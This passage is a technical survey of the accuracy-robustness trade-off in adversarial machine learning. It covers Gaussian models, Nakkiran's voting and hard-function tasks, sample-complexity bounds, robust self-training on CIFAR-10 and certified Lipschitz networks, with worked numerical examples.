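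They first showed that a linear classifier is optimal. Among sets with the same probability under a normal distribution, a half-space has the ε-neighbourhood with the lowest probability. Any other classifier, including a deep network, can therefore be replaced by a linear one without raising standard or adversarial error. The best attack on a linear classifier moves every input straight towards the boundary by ε. This has the same effect as moving both class means closer to the boundary by ε, so the most robust classifier is the Bayes classifier for the shifted means.

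If the classes are equally common, the boundary lies halfway between the means in both cases, so the two optimal classifiers are the same. This is why accuracy and robustness did not conflict in the one-dimensional example with means −1 and +1.

Accuracy and robustness do conflict if one class is rarer. Suppose 20% of inputs belong to class +1, the means are still −1 and +1, and ε = 0.5. The Bayes classifier predicts +1 above a threshold of 0.69 and has a standard error of 11.2% and an adversarial error of 20.8%. The most robust classifier has a threshold of 1.39, a standard error of 13.7% and an adversarial error of 18.6%. Its threshold is higher because the attack effectively moves the means closer together, which makes each input weaker evidence of its class, so a larger input is needed to justify predicting the rare class. The most robust classifier therefore misclassifies 65% of unperturbed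 inputs from the rare class, compared with 38% for the Bayes classifier.

With three classes in a row, the best robust rule of this kind may never predict the middle class. If the strip assigned to that class is narrower than 2ε, the adversary can push every point out of it, so the strip adds no robustness for the middle class and reduces it for the neighbouring classes. A small change in how common the classes are can make the strip disappear suddenly.

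### Many weak features under an l-infinity adversary

Accuracy and robustness can conflict even when the classes are equally common, if the adversary can change each feature by up to ε (an l-infinity limit). Dobriban and colleagues showed that the best linear classifier against this adversary reduces the size of each feature's mean by ε and ignores any feature whose mean is smaller than ε, whereas the Bayes classifier weights every feature by its full mean. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) showed that, when the features are independent, the two classifiers agree if and only if all nonzero means have the same size and that size is at least ε. They consider this symmetry very unlikely in practice.

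They also showed that the disagreement can increase standard error very little. For small enough ε, the most robust classifier's standard error exceeds that of the Bayes classifier by at most a constant times ε². This is consistent with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, where a tiny ε has a large effect, because the bound holds only for radii that are small compared with the weak features' means.

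A Gaussian version of their task shows the difference. The reliable feature is normal with mean 1.645y and variance 1, so its sign matches y 95% of the time. The 10,000 weak features remain, with η = 0.03. The Bayes classifier has a standard accuracy of 99.97%. The rule for reducing the means gives the following accuracies.

| Radius | Bayes classifier, adversarial accuracy | Most robust classifier, standard accuracy | Most robust classifier, adversarial accuracy |
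|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5η | 98.2% | 99.94% | 98.7% |
| η | 78.1% | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| 2η | 3.1% | 95.0% | 94.4% |

At a radius of η/2, accuracy and robustness hardly conflict. At η, the most robust classifier uses none of the weak features and loses almost five percentage points of standard accuracy. The ε² bound covers radii up to about 0.65η in this example, so it does not apply to the last two rows.

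### Unequal variances

Under an l2 adversary, equally common classes can also conflict if some features vary much more than others. The Bayes classifier trusts a feature with a small mean if it also has a small variance, but the adversary can move that feature just as far as any other. For a mixture with covariance matrix Σ, the Bayes classifier's weights are Σ⁻¹μ. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the weights with the lowest adversarial error as

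(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix and τ is a number that grows with the radius. In effect, the most robust classifier adds τ to every feature's variance.

Suppose that one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The Bayes classifier gives the second feature 20 times the weight of the first. At ε = 0.25, τ is about 0.19, and the most robust classifier gives the second feature about 1.2 times the weight of the first. Its standard accuracy is 89%, down from 98.7% for the Bayes classifier, but its adversarial accuracy is 80%, up from 50%.

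Kumano's main result concerns a simplified transformer, the type of network used in language models. It learns a new task from labelled examples in its input, without changing its weights. After adversarial training on many Gaussian tasks, it can approach the lowest possible adversarial error on a new one using only unaltered examples. Ordinary training cannot achieve this, even with unlimited tasks and examples. With the same unlimited data, adversarial training can still raise the standard error. The number of layers that suffices depends on how many different variances matter to the task but not on the radius, so robustness does not require a deeper network in this setting.

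These comparisons assume enough data to identify the best classifier. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, studied linear classifiers trained on a limited number of examples and found that whether adversarial training raises or lowers standard accuracy can depend on the norm. If a linear classifier can fit all the training data robustly, l2 adversarial training leaves standard accuracy unchanged and l-infinity training lowers it. If no linear classifier can, l2 training raises standard accuracy, while l-infinity training first raises it and then lowers it as the radius grows.

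### Data with few underlying dimensions

In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, every weak feature has its own independent noise, so the data vary in all d + 1 dimensions. Real images vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixel values. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2021) cites estimates of about 14 dimensions for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, and about 35 for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values.

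One study uses Gaussian classes in k dimensions that a fixed matrix maps into a larger space of d dimensions. If each of the d coordinates has variance 1 and the matrix stretches all k directions equally, it multiplies distances by √(d/k). An l2 adversary with a fixed radius therefore becomes weaker relative to these distances as d/k grows, and the boundary error of the Bayes classifier shrinks to zero. The Bayes classifier is then nearly optimal for both accuracy and robustness. However, a classifier that uses only the first coordinate keeps a boundary error above a fixed positive amount, whatever the dimensions.

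An l-infinity adversary may change all d coordinates at once, so the length of its changes also grows with √d. In the same example, the theorem then requires ε to be small compared with 1/√k, and a larger d no longer helps. The result is therefore less reassuring about the l-infinity attacks in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues.

Javanmard and Mehrabi also fitted Gaussian mixtures to MNIST so they could compute the Bayes classifier for the fitted distribution. Its boundary error vanished as the number of underlying dimensions fell relative to the number of pixels. This supports the theory for distributions that resemble handwritten digits, but real digits need not follow the fitted model exactly.

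### Whether natural images have this conflict

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues requires a radius large enough to reverse features that predict the label. In the example with d = 10,000, attacking a typical input of class +1 whose reliable feature is correct produces values for which the odds favor class −1 by more than three million to one. A classifier that changes its answer is responding correctly to the evidence, and it counts as wrong only because adversarial error is measured against the original label.

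Small changes to photographs do not seem to work this way, since people still recognise the object. A common argument is therefore that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on natural images because human vision is. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machines on some image benchmarks, possibly because machines also use fragile features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may get part of their accuracy from fragile features and lose it when adversarial training makes those features unusable.

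People classify most photographs correctly, and small changes rarely fool them. This is good evidence against a conflict as severe as the one between 99.87% and 0.13%, but weaker evidence about the last few percentage points of accuracy, where machines can outperform people.

Results for Gaussian data can also fail to carry over to images. Hayes adversarially trained a linear classifier on one-dimensional Gaussian classes with means −1 and +1, using a radius of 20, enough to move almost every training point deep into the other class. Its standard accuracy was still 84.06%, close to the maximum of 84.13%. The classifier has a single weight and is optimal whenever that weight is positive, which it was more often than not during training. Hayes did not find this resilience in a network trained on CIFAR-10.

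## Tasks where only a more complex classifier can be robust

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, took human vision as a sign that robust image classifiers exist, and asked why trained models are less robust. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had proposed that a robust classifier takes more examples to learn, and Bubeck and colleagues that it takes more computation. Nakkiran examined a third hypothesis, that a robust classifier has to be more complex than an accurate one. If so, a search among simple classifiers will fail no matter how much data or time it has, and accuracy and robustness can conflict among simple classifiers even though a more complex one has both. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies to every classifier, so greater complexity cannot remove the conflict it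 describes.

Nakkiran also wanted to explain why trained networks withstand random noise much better than adversarial changes of the same size. Both tasks in the paper have this property.

### A vote among 40,000 weak coordinates

In the voting task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of the d coordinates independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The simple classifiers are the linear ones, which output the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates.

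The obvious classifier gives every coordinate the same weight. Each coordinate adds 0.02 in favour of the correct label on average, with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. (The paper writes the mean as 0.01, a mistake that changes some constants but not the argument.) With 40,000 coordinates, the total favours the correct label by 800 on average, with a standard deviation of about 200. The classifier is wrong only when the total falls at least four standard deviations below its mean, so the standard error is about 3 in 100,000.

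If random noise, uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, is added to every coordinate, the noise terms mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of only 58, which raises the error to about 6 in 100,000. An adversary with the same l-infinity limit can push every coordinate against the label, for a total shift of 0.5 × 40,000 = 20,000, or 25 times the average lead. Even with a radius of 0.03, the adversary can shift the sum by 1,200, which produces an adversarial error of about 98%.

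The remedy is to round each coordinate to −1 or +1, whichever is nearer, before counting the votes. A change of less than 1 cannot reverse the sign of a coordinate, so this attack destroys no information, unlike the attack in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Rounding recovers the original input exactly, and the adversarial error drops back to 3 in 100,000.

### The trade-off among linear classifiers

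No choice of weights makes a linear classifier robust on this task. With weights w₁, …, w_d, the adversary can reduce the correct class's lead in the vote by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), while the average lead is at most 0.02 times the same sum. For ε above 0.02, the classifier is therefore correct under attack only when the lead exceeds its average by at least (ε − 0.02)(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, the probability of this is at most exp(−(ε − 0.02)²/2). At ε = 0.5, every linear classifier has an adversarial error of at least about 11%.

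That guarantee is weak because it also covers classifiers that use a single coordinate. If a classifier takes an equally weighted vote of k coordinates, its accuracy under attack is at most exp(−(ε − 0.02)²k/2), which shrinks quickly as k grows. The actual errors for such votes at ε = 0.5 are as follows.

| Coordinates counted | Standard error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
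| 5 | 48% | 80% |
| 101 | 42% | over 99.99% |
| 10,001 | 2.3% | practically 100% |
| 40,000 | 0.003% | practically 100% |

The most robust of these votes is almost useless as a classifier. This trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from the restriction to linear votes, but someone who tried only linear votes could easily attribute it to the data.

Nakkiran summarises the conflict in an inequality. For every ε above 0.02 and below 1 there is a positive constant γ, the same for all d, such that

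adversarial error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1.

The inequality covers only unweighted votes, in which each coordinate counts fully or not at all. A vote among k coordinates fails when all k are wrong, so its standard error is at least 0.49 to the power k. The proof combines this bound with the limit on accuracy under attack, which eliminates k and gives γ = (ε − 0.02)²/(2 ln(1/0.49)), or about 0.16 at ε = 0.5. The inequality proves that the two errors conflict but greatly understates the conflict. For the vote among all 40,000 coordinates, it guarantees only that the adversarial error is at least 81%, and the true figure is much higher.

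It is debatable whether the rounded vote is more complex. A linear vote with no constant term has d weights and a VC dimension of d, and rounding the coordinates first changes neither number. A neural network would need an extra layer to do the rounding, so it would be larger. The voting task shows that a family of classifiers can lack the robust rule, but it doesn't show that the robust rule needs a more complex family.

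Rounding is also specific to data with two possible values. It could help somewhat on MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white, but in colour photographs the intermediate values matter.

### A label that is easy to read and hard to compute

Perhaps a robust classifier is always a simple one with a little preprocessing. Nakkiran's other task rules this out. Choose a function g that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of m bits. To generate an example, draw a random string z and set the label to y = g(z). The input has m + 1 coordinates,

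x = (εy, z).

A standard classifier can label every input correctly by checking only whether the first coordinate is zero. But an adversary with an l-infinity radius of ε can set that coordinate to zero whatever the label is. If ε is below 0.5, the bits of z remain readable after any allowed change, so a robust classifier can round them and compute g(z) without error.

A classifier cannot be robust without computing g. If a fast classifier were usually right on the attacked inputs, it would give a fast way to compute g, because each of these inputs has the form (0, z), which anyone can write down without knowing g(z). So if g takes exponential time to compute noticeably better than by guessing, every faster classifier has an adversarial error close to 50%.

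A counting argument shows that such functions exist. There are 2 to the power 2^m functions on m bits and far too few short programs to cover them, so a g chosen at random is almost certainly hard. This remains true even if the program can store information prepared for that particular g, as a trained network does in its weights. By the same argument, for m = 100 and any given network architecture with 32-bit weights, almost every g would require more than 10²⁷ weights for an adversarial error of 40%, while the standard classifier reads only one number.

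In the full version of the task, every coordinate is uniform between 0 and 1, with values that wrap round from 1 to 0, so no single coordinate reveals the label. The information is in the gaps between paired coordinates. One pair encodes each bit of z with a gap of 0 or 1/2, and another m pairs each encode the label with a gap of 0 or 2ε. An adversary with ε below 1/8 can close every gap of 2ε by moving the two coordinates together, but cannot make a gap of 1/2 look like a gap of 0. Random noise of the same size leaves the label easy to read. If the label is 0, noise never opens a gap as wide as 2ε. If the label is 1, each pair has an even chance of keeping a gap at least that wide, and with 100 pairs at least one almost certainly will.

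### More data, more computation or more capacity

In the voting task the robust rule is known in advance, so neither data nor computing time for learning is scarce, and only the capacity hypothesis applies. The task with the hard function supports that hypothesis much more strongly, with running time as the measure of capacity. It can also support the other two hypotheses. If a learner has to discover a random g from examples, it would have to see a sizeable share of all 2^m strings, because each example reveals the value of g on only one string.

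Nakkiran acknowledges that the hypotheses can overlap in practice. Gradient descent might fail to find a robust network both because it is too weak a search method and because the networks it finds are too simple.

A task supports the computational hypothesis by itself only if a small, fast robust classifier exists and there is enough data to identify it, but no feasible algorithm can find it. Bubeck and colleagues came close by taking normally distributed data and planting two well-separated classes in a few randomly chosen directions. They matched many of the planted distributions' moments (averages of powers, such as the mean and variance) to those of a normal distribution, so averages over the data reveal almost nothing about the planted structure. A number of examples polynomial in d is enough to identify a robust classifier. But any algorithm that learns only from estimated averages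 needs exponentially many averages, and Bubeck and colleagues point out that such algorithms include stochastic gradient descent and most other standard methods. The bound does not depend on any unproved assumption, but it does not apply to algorithms that use individual examples in other ways.

Cryptography can extend the result to all polynomial-time algorithms. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) made one class from truly random bit strings and the other from strings produced by a generator based on a large number N, the product of two primes. They then added a coordinate that reveals the label. Without that coordinate, a classifier that stores the two primes can still tell the classes apart quickly, but a learner who has only examples cannot, assuming that no efficient algorithm can distinguish squares from certain non-squares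 modulo N without the primes.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, noticed that this fast classifier tolerates changes to only a fixed number of bits, however long the string is. Their own task uses an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to a message to undo limited tampering. Each input encodes a random string together with one more bit, which is either the output of a secret-key function on that string or its opposite, depending on the class. A classifier that has the key can decode the input and check the bit even if an adversary has altered an eighth of the encoded bits. Without the key, a learner can do no better than guess once the adversary has erased the part of the input that gives away the class. The result assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute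 but hard to invert, and most of cryptography needs at least that assumption.

### Whether the assumptions still hold after 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time for v variables as roughly 2^(v · log log v/√log v), which is less than exponential but far more than polynomial. The refutation doesn't affect Nakkiran's hard function, which relies on counting, or the result on estimated averages, which is a theorem. The cryptographic tasks assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. One-way functions would be impossible if P equalled NP, but whether it does was still an open question in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears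 the Crown* (2026).

Degwekar and colleagues also built tasks on learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used the new methods to derive an attack on special forms of this problem. The attack is conditional, takes more than polynomial time and is not practical. Anthropic has published a quantum attack on related encryption standards, but Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that this attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

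The assumption about products of two primes is the least secure. Martin says claims that AI had broken RSA, an encryption system that relies on the difficulty of factoring, are false. However, Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. Zvi (2026) says in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the findings behind the warning are unpublished. If factoring turned out to be easy, the task built on it would no longer be hard to learn robustly, but the task that needs only one-way functions could remain so.

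### Whether image recognition is such a task

Nakkiran concedes that a function this hard is unlikely to appear in nature, and suggests replacing it with one that is hard only for neural networks of a certain size. That example would be more realistic, but still invented. People quickly recognise slightly altered photographs, which is good evidence against an exponential gap between accurate and robust classifiers. But a robust network might still need to be a hundred times larger than an accurate one.

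Degwekar and colleagues give a different reason to doubt that photographs resemble the cryptographic tasks. They proved, as a converse, that any task with an efficient but hard-to-learn robust classifier can be turned into a one-way function and, with some further properties, into a weak form of public-key encryption. They would find it very surprising if classifying natural images produced either, so they suspect that efficient robust classifiers for such tasks can be learned efficiently and that nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The converse uses a demanding definition of "hard to learn", under which a single efficient attack must defeat every classifier that an efficient algorithm could learn. It also counts any polynomial running time as efficient, so a qualifying method could still be much too slow to use.

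If the conflict on images arises because the models are too simple, it should ease as they become more complex, whereas a conflict in the data would remain. The first explanation is consistent with a 2026 proof that robust classifiers stay close to the Bayes classifier when nothing restricts their form. It is also consistent with the finding of Mądry and colleagues, cited by Nakkiran, that larger networks were more robust up to a point, although this may also be because larger networks are easier to train.

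## Too few examples: when a robust rule exists but is hard to learn

A robust classifier can be just as simple as an accurate one and still need many more examples to learn. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for two normally distributed classes in d dimensions, with means +θ and −θ and variance σ² in every direction. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size, and σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4). The adversary can change each coordinate of an input by up to a fixed amount, the l-infinity radius. The learner has to estimate θ from examples.

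A natural estimate, w, is the average of the training inputs after reversing the sign of those from class −1. The classifier outputs the sign of w·x, and

adversarial error = Φ( (ε‖w‖₁ − w·θ) / (σ‖w‖₂) ),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂ is the length of w. Setting ε = 0 gives the standard error. Suppose that d = 1,000,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, σ = 20 and ε = 0.25. The formula then gives the following errors.

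| Training examples | Standard error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | over 99.99% |
| 16 | practically 0% | 57% |
| 20 | practically 0% | 17% |
| 25 | practically 0% | 1.6% |

After one example, each weight is off by about 20, although the correct weight has magnitude 1. On an ordinary input, these mistakes mostly cancel over a million coordinates. The adversary prevents this by moving every coordinate against the sign of its weight, and large wrong weights make the attack stronger. A robust linear rule does exist, because a classifier with w = θ would have almost no adversarial error.

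### The exact rate

Schmidt and colleagues proved that a single example is enough for a standard error of 1%. For robustness at a radius between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, the number of examples n that a learner needs satisfies

c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d,

where c and c′ are constants. With 100 times as many dimensions, the averaging classifier needs about ten times as many examples. Two later papers, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, and Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, quote the requirement as proportional to d, but the theorem gives √d.

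The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, even with unlimited computing time. To prove it, Schmidt and colleagues draw θ at random from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the best estimate of θ has coordinates of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)). The adversary subtracts this estimate from inputs of class +1 and adds it to inputs of class −1. Given only the training examples, the two classes now have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The attack works as long as the largest coordinate of the estimate is at most ε. The largest of d standard normal numbers is about √(2 log d), so the attack works until n reaches roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d), where σ² is proportional to √d.

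The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also considered inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, as in Nakkiran's voting task, but with an unknown pattern of signs for each class. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. If the learner rounds the coordinates first, one example is enough for both. Replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed filters that do something similar greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. The original network could have learned these filters, so the change reduced its capacity. On CIFAR-10, the filters made no significant difference.

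Image classifiers show signs of the same shortage. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network that fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set even under attack. On test images, its standard error was about 13% and its adversarial error was 53%. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, adversarial accuracy kept improving as the training set grew, well after standard accuracy had levelled off.

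### How correctly labelled examples can raise standard error

A shortage of examples explains why adversarial error stays high, but not why adversarial training increases standard error. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) gives an explanation for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Error here is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true value. In the paper's setting, the labels contain no noise and the allowed changes to an input never alter its correct label, so the true function has zero standard and adversarial error.

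Here is their three-dimensional example with numbers filled in. Suppose the true function is y = 4x₁ + 4x₃, so the second coordinate is irrelevant. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), with label 4. Many weight vectors fit it, and the learner picks the shortest, (0, 0, 4). Its third weight is correct, but its first is 0 instead of 4.

Adding an altered copy of the training input, (1, 1, 0), whose correct label is also 4, means the first two weights must add up to 4. The shortest way to do this is to split the 4 equally, which gives (2, 2, 4). The error in the first weight falls from 4 to 2, but the second weight, which was correct, is now wrong by 2.

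Whether this helps depends on how much ordinary inputs vary in each coordinate. If the coordinates have mean 0 and the first two both have variance 1, the standard error falls from 4² = 16 to 2² + 2² = 8. If the second coordinate instead has variance 10, the standard error rises from 16 to 2² + 10 × 2² = 44. In this example, the standard error rises whenever the second coordinate's variance is more than three times the first's.

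Raghunathan and colleagues proved a general formula. Let Σ be the inputs' covariance matrix, v the part of the original weight error that the added data correct, and u the part that remains. Then

old standard error − new standard error = vᵀΣv + 2uᵀΣv.

The first term measures the benefit of the correction and is never negative. The second can be negative, because the two parts of the original error may have partly cancelled each other. In the example, v = (2, 2, 0) and u = (2, −2, 0). The two parts cancelled exactly in the second weight, so correcting only one left the other uncancelled. The first term is 44 and the second is −72, which accounts for the rise of 28.

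The added data cannot raise the standard error if all directions have equal variance or if the data determine the function completely. In other cases the error can rise because the learner favors small values for all weights equally, although mistakes in some weights increase the error much more than mistakes in others.

If this explanation is right, the loss of accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the gap in standard error between adversarially and ordinarily trained networks narrowed as they added labelled images. They take this as a sign that the gap could vanish with unlimited data, although it could also level off above zero.

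### Robust self-training

Unlabelled inputs can reveal the directions in which the data vary most. Robust self-training first trains an accurate but fragile model on the labelled data in the ordinary way, then uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs. It then trains a second model adversarially on both sets.

In the regression example, suppose that every allowed change is along the line from (0, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 0). The second model must fit the training input and give the same answer before and after any allowed change, so its first two weights must still add up to 4. Among such models, the method now picks the one whose predictions on ordinary inputs are closest to the first model's. With variances of 1 and 10, this gives values of about 3.64 and 0.36 for those two weights and a standard error of about 1.5, compared with 16 for ordinary training and 44 after simply adding the altered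 copy. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited unlabelled inputs, this version of the method never has a higher standard error than the first model, and that its adversarial error equals its standard error.

In the Gaussian model, the extra examples required by the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues do not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a learner with only enough labels for modest standard accuracy can become robust by labelling further inputs itself. It needs only a constant factor more inputs in total than it would with fully labelled data. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) contains a similar theorem.

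Carmon and colleagues collected 500,000 unlabelled images resembling those in CIFAR-10. Raghunathan and colleagues used these images to train networks of one fixed design at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, then tested the networks with 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Standard error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 4.8% | 99.2% |
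| Ordinary self-training | yes | 3.6% | 99.7% |
| Adversarial training | no | 12.7% | 54.2% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | yes | 8.2% | 41.5% |
| TRADES | no | 16.0% | 44.6% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 10.3% | 36.9% |

Both errors fell with no change in network size. The unlabelled images help ordinary training too, so a fair comparison uses them for both ordinary and adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 percentage points without the unlabelled images and by 4.6 with them. More data therefore removed a good part of the conflict between standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but not all of it.

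On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra training images. Robust self-training on these images still raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

### When more data widens the gap

More data removes a conflict only if the most accurate rule is also the most robust one. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculated exact curves for both errors when n and p grow in a fixed ratio. Their labels contain noise, and the adversary's changes do alter the correct answer. For one example, the worst-case loss under an l2 adversary is

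½ ( |y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₂ )²,

so adversarial training penalises long weight vectors. With fewer examples than parameters, a moderate penalty lowers the standard error because it limits how closely the model fits noise. With ten times as many examples as parameters, there is little noise left to suppress, and the standard error soon rises with the training radius. Even with unlimited data, the most robust weights are shorter than the true ones. A larger training set brings adversarial training closer to the best available compromise but cannot remove the need for one.

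Without an adversary, the standard error peaks when the number of parameters p is about equal to the number of training examples n, then falls as p increases further. Javanmard and colleagues found that adversarial training produces a similar peak, which moves to larger models as the training radius grows.

Chen and colleagues studied Gaussian classes under an l-infinity adversary and measured the gap between the losses of ordinary and robust linear classifiers on unaltered inputs. In their setting, the robust classifier ignores any feature whose observed average is smaller than ε. If the feature's true mean is larger than ε, the gap first widens, because the ordinary classifier learns to use the feature sooner, and then closes once there is enough data for the observed average to reliably exceed ε. If the true mean is smaller than ε, more data makes the robust classifier more likely to ignore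 the feature, and the gap keeps growing.

Min and colleagues found that the robust classifier's loss on unaltered inputs can fall, rise and fall again as the training set grows. This happens when ε is slightly below the features' mean, and the rise can last arbitrarily long as ε approaches that mean. Most of these results use a linear loss, which depends on confidence as well as correctness, so the share of misclassified inputs need not follow the same curve. However, Min and colleagues proved that more data can also increase this share in a small two-dimensional task.

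### A robust rule that takes exponentially many examples

In the Gaussian model, the number of examples needed for robustness grows only with the square root of the dimension. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, proved that the requirement can grow exponentially. For any number of training examples n, they constructed a set of tasks with three properties:

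- Every task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
- One learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% standard accuracy on every task.
- Every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over the tasks and training sets.

The construction closely resembles Nakkiran's hard function. One tiny coordinate reveals the label until the adversary sets it to zero. For n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, 23 dimensions are enough. The other 22 coordinates are +1 or −1 at random, and a function φ of them determines the label.

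These coordinates have 2²² = 4,194,304 possible combinations, and the training set can cover at most 1.2% of them. If φ is equally likely to be any function, the learner can only guess on the combinations it hasn't seen. Even if it is right on every combination it has seen, its robust accuracy is at most 50.6% on average.

In general, the construction needs ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 dimensions. Prach and Lampert also proved that, for inputs in a unit cube, the number of examples needed grows at most exponentially with the dimension d. If some classifier is robust at l-infinity radius δ, then 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples give the nearest-neighbour rule 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2.

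The theorem averages over every possible φ, and almost all of these functions have no pattern to learn. Most also require an enormous classifier, as the counting argument for Nakkiran's task shows, so both capacity and data are scarce. The Gaussian model illustrates a shortage of data more cleanly, because its robust rule is linear and a learner can find it by averaging.

### Training-set size and fragile directions in real images

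Prach and Lampert then tested how much the amount of data matters for images. They used 1-Lipschitz networks, whose outputs never move further than their inputs do. This guarantees that if the correct class has a large enough lead, no allowed change to the input can alter the answer. The accuracies are therefore certified for changes with an l2 norm of up to 36/255 (about 0.14).

On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert kept the total computation equal by training for more passes on smaller sets. Increasing computation alone helped much less. Results on MNIST and CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 classes, fitted the same S-shaped curve, in which certified accuracy starts near chance, rises roughly with the logarithm of the training-set size, and levels off as it approaches 100%.

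Prach and Lampert also looked for fragile but useful directions in CIFAR-10. They used principal component analysis, which sorts directions in the input space by how much the images vary along them. They kept only some of the 3,072 directions and trained both ordinary and 1-Lipschitz networks on the result.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | Certified accuracy, training images | Certified accuracy, test images |
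|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |

An ordinary network can classify 85% of test images correctly using only directions that carry 2% of the variance. With only the last 1,024 directions, which carry 0.02%, it still reaches 39% accuracy. These results are evidence that natural images contain faint patterns that help to predict the label but are too small for a robust classifier to use. The pictures from Tsipras and colleagues could not provide that evidence.

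The final row resembles the theorem's construction, with large features that are hard to generalise from and small ones that are easy. The full data set is less extreme. Removing all the faint directions lowers an ordinary network's accuracy by only three points, so the other directions also contain most of the faint ones' information about the label.

Prach and Lampert estimate from distances between images that CIFAR-10 has about 28 underlying dimensions. With that many dimensions, the training set would need at least 10³¹ images for a typical test image to have a training image within an l2 distance of about 1. A robust classifier for photographs therefore has to find regularities and cannot rely on a close match in its training data.

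### Large enough to fit, but not robust on new images

Prach and Lampert tested whether their networks were too small by training two of them on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 passes without the usual random cropping and flipping. Both fitted the training images robustly. One, a fully connected network, had almost perfect certified accuracy on these images even at a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius. Both did much worse on test images.

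Another experiment suggests that the restrictions on 1-Lipschitz networks do not make them generalise badly. Prach and Lampert trained one architecture with different loss settings. One setting gave 93.2% standard accuracy and no certified accuracy, and another gave 76.8% standard accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. The architecture could generalise well, and similar networks could fit robustly, but no setting achieved both.

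With 50,000 training images, size therefore did not limit these networks. But fitting those images robustly is easier than classifying all similar photographs robustly, and Prach and Lampert expect larger models to help once there is far more data. When they trained on up to a million generated images, the gains from adding images eventually diminished for networks of fixed size.

A richer model can also help when a simpler one already fits the training data robustly. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) describes an earlier proof that, for a certain family of classifiers with a VC dimension of only 1, every method that selects a single member can fail however many examples it has, even though some member is perfectly robust. The remedy is to train many members on random parts of the data and take a majority vote. Each member may be wrong on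 some altered copy of a new input, but they tend to fail on different copies, so the majority is usually right on all of them. The resulting classifier may fall outside the original family, and for some families it must combine a number of members exponential in the VC dimension.

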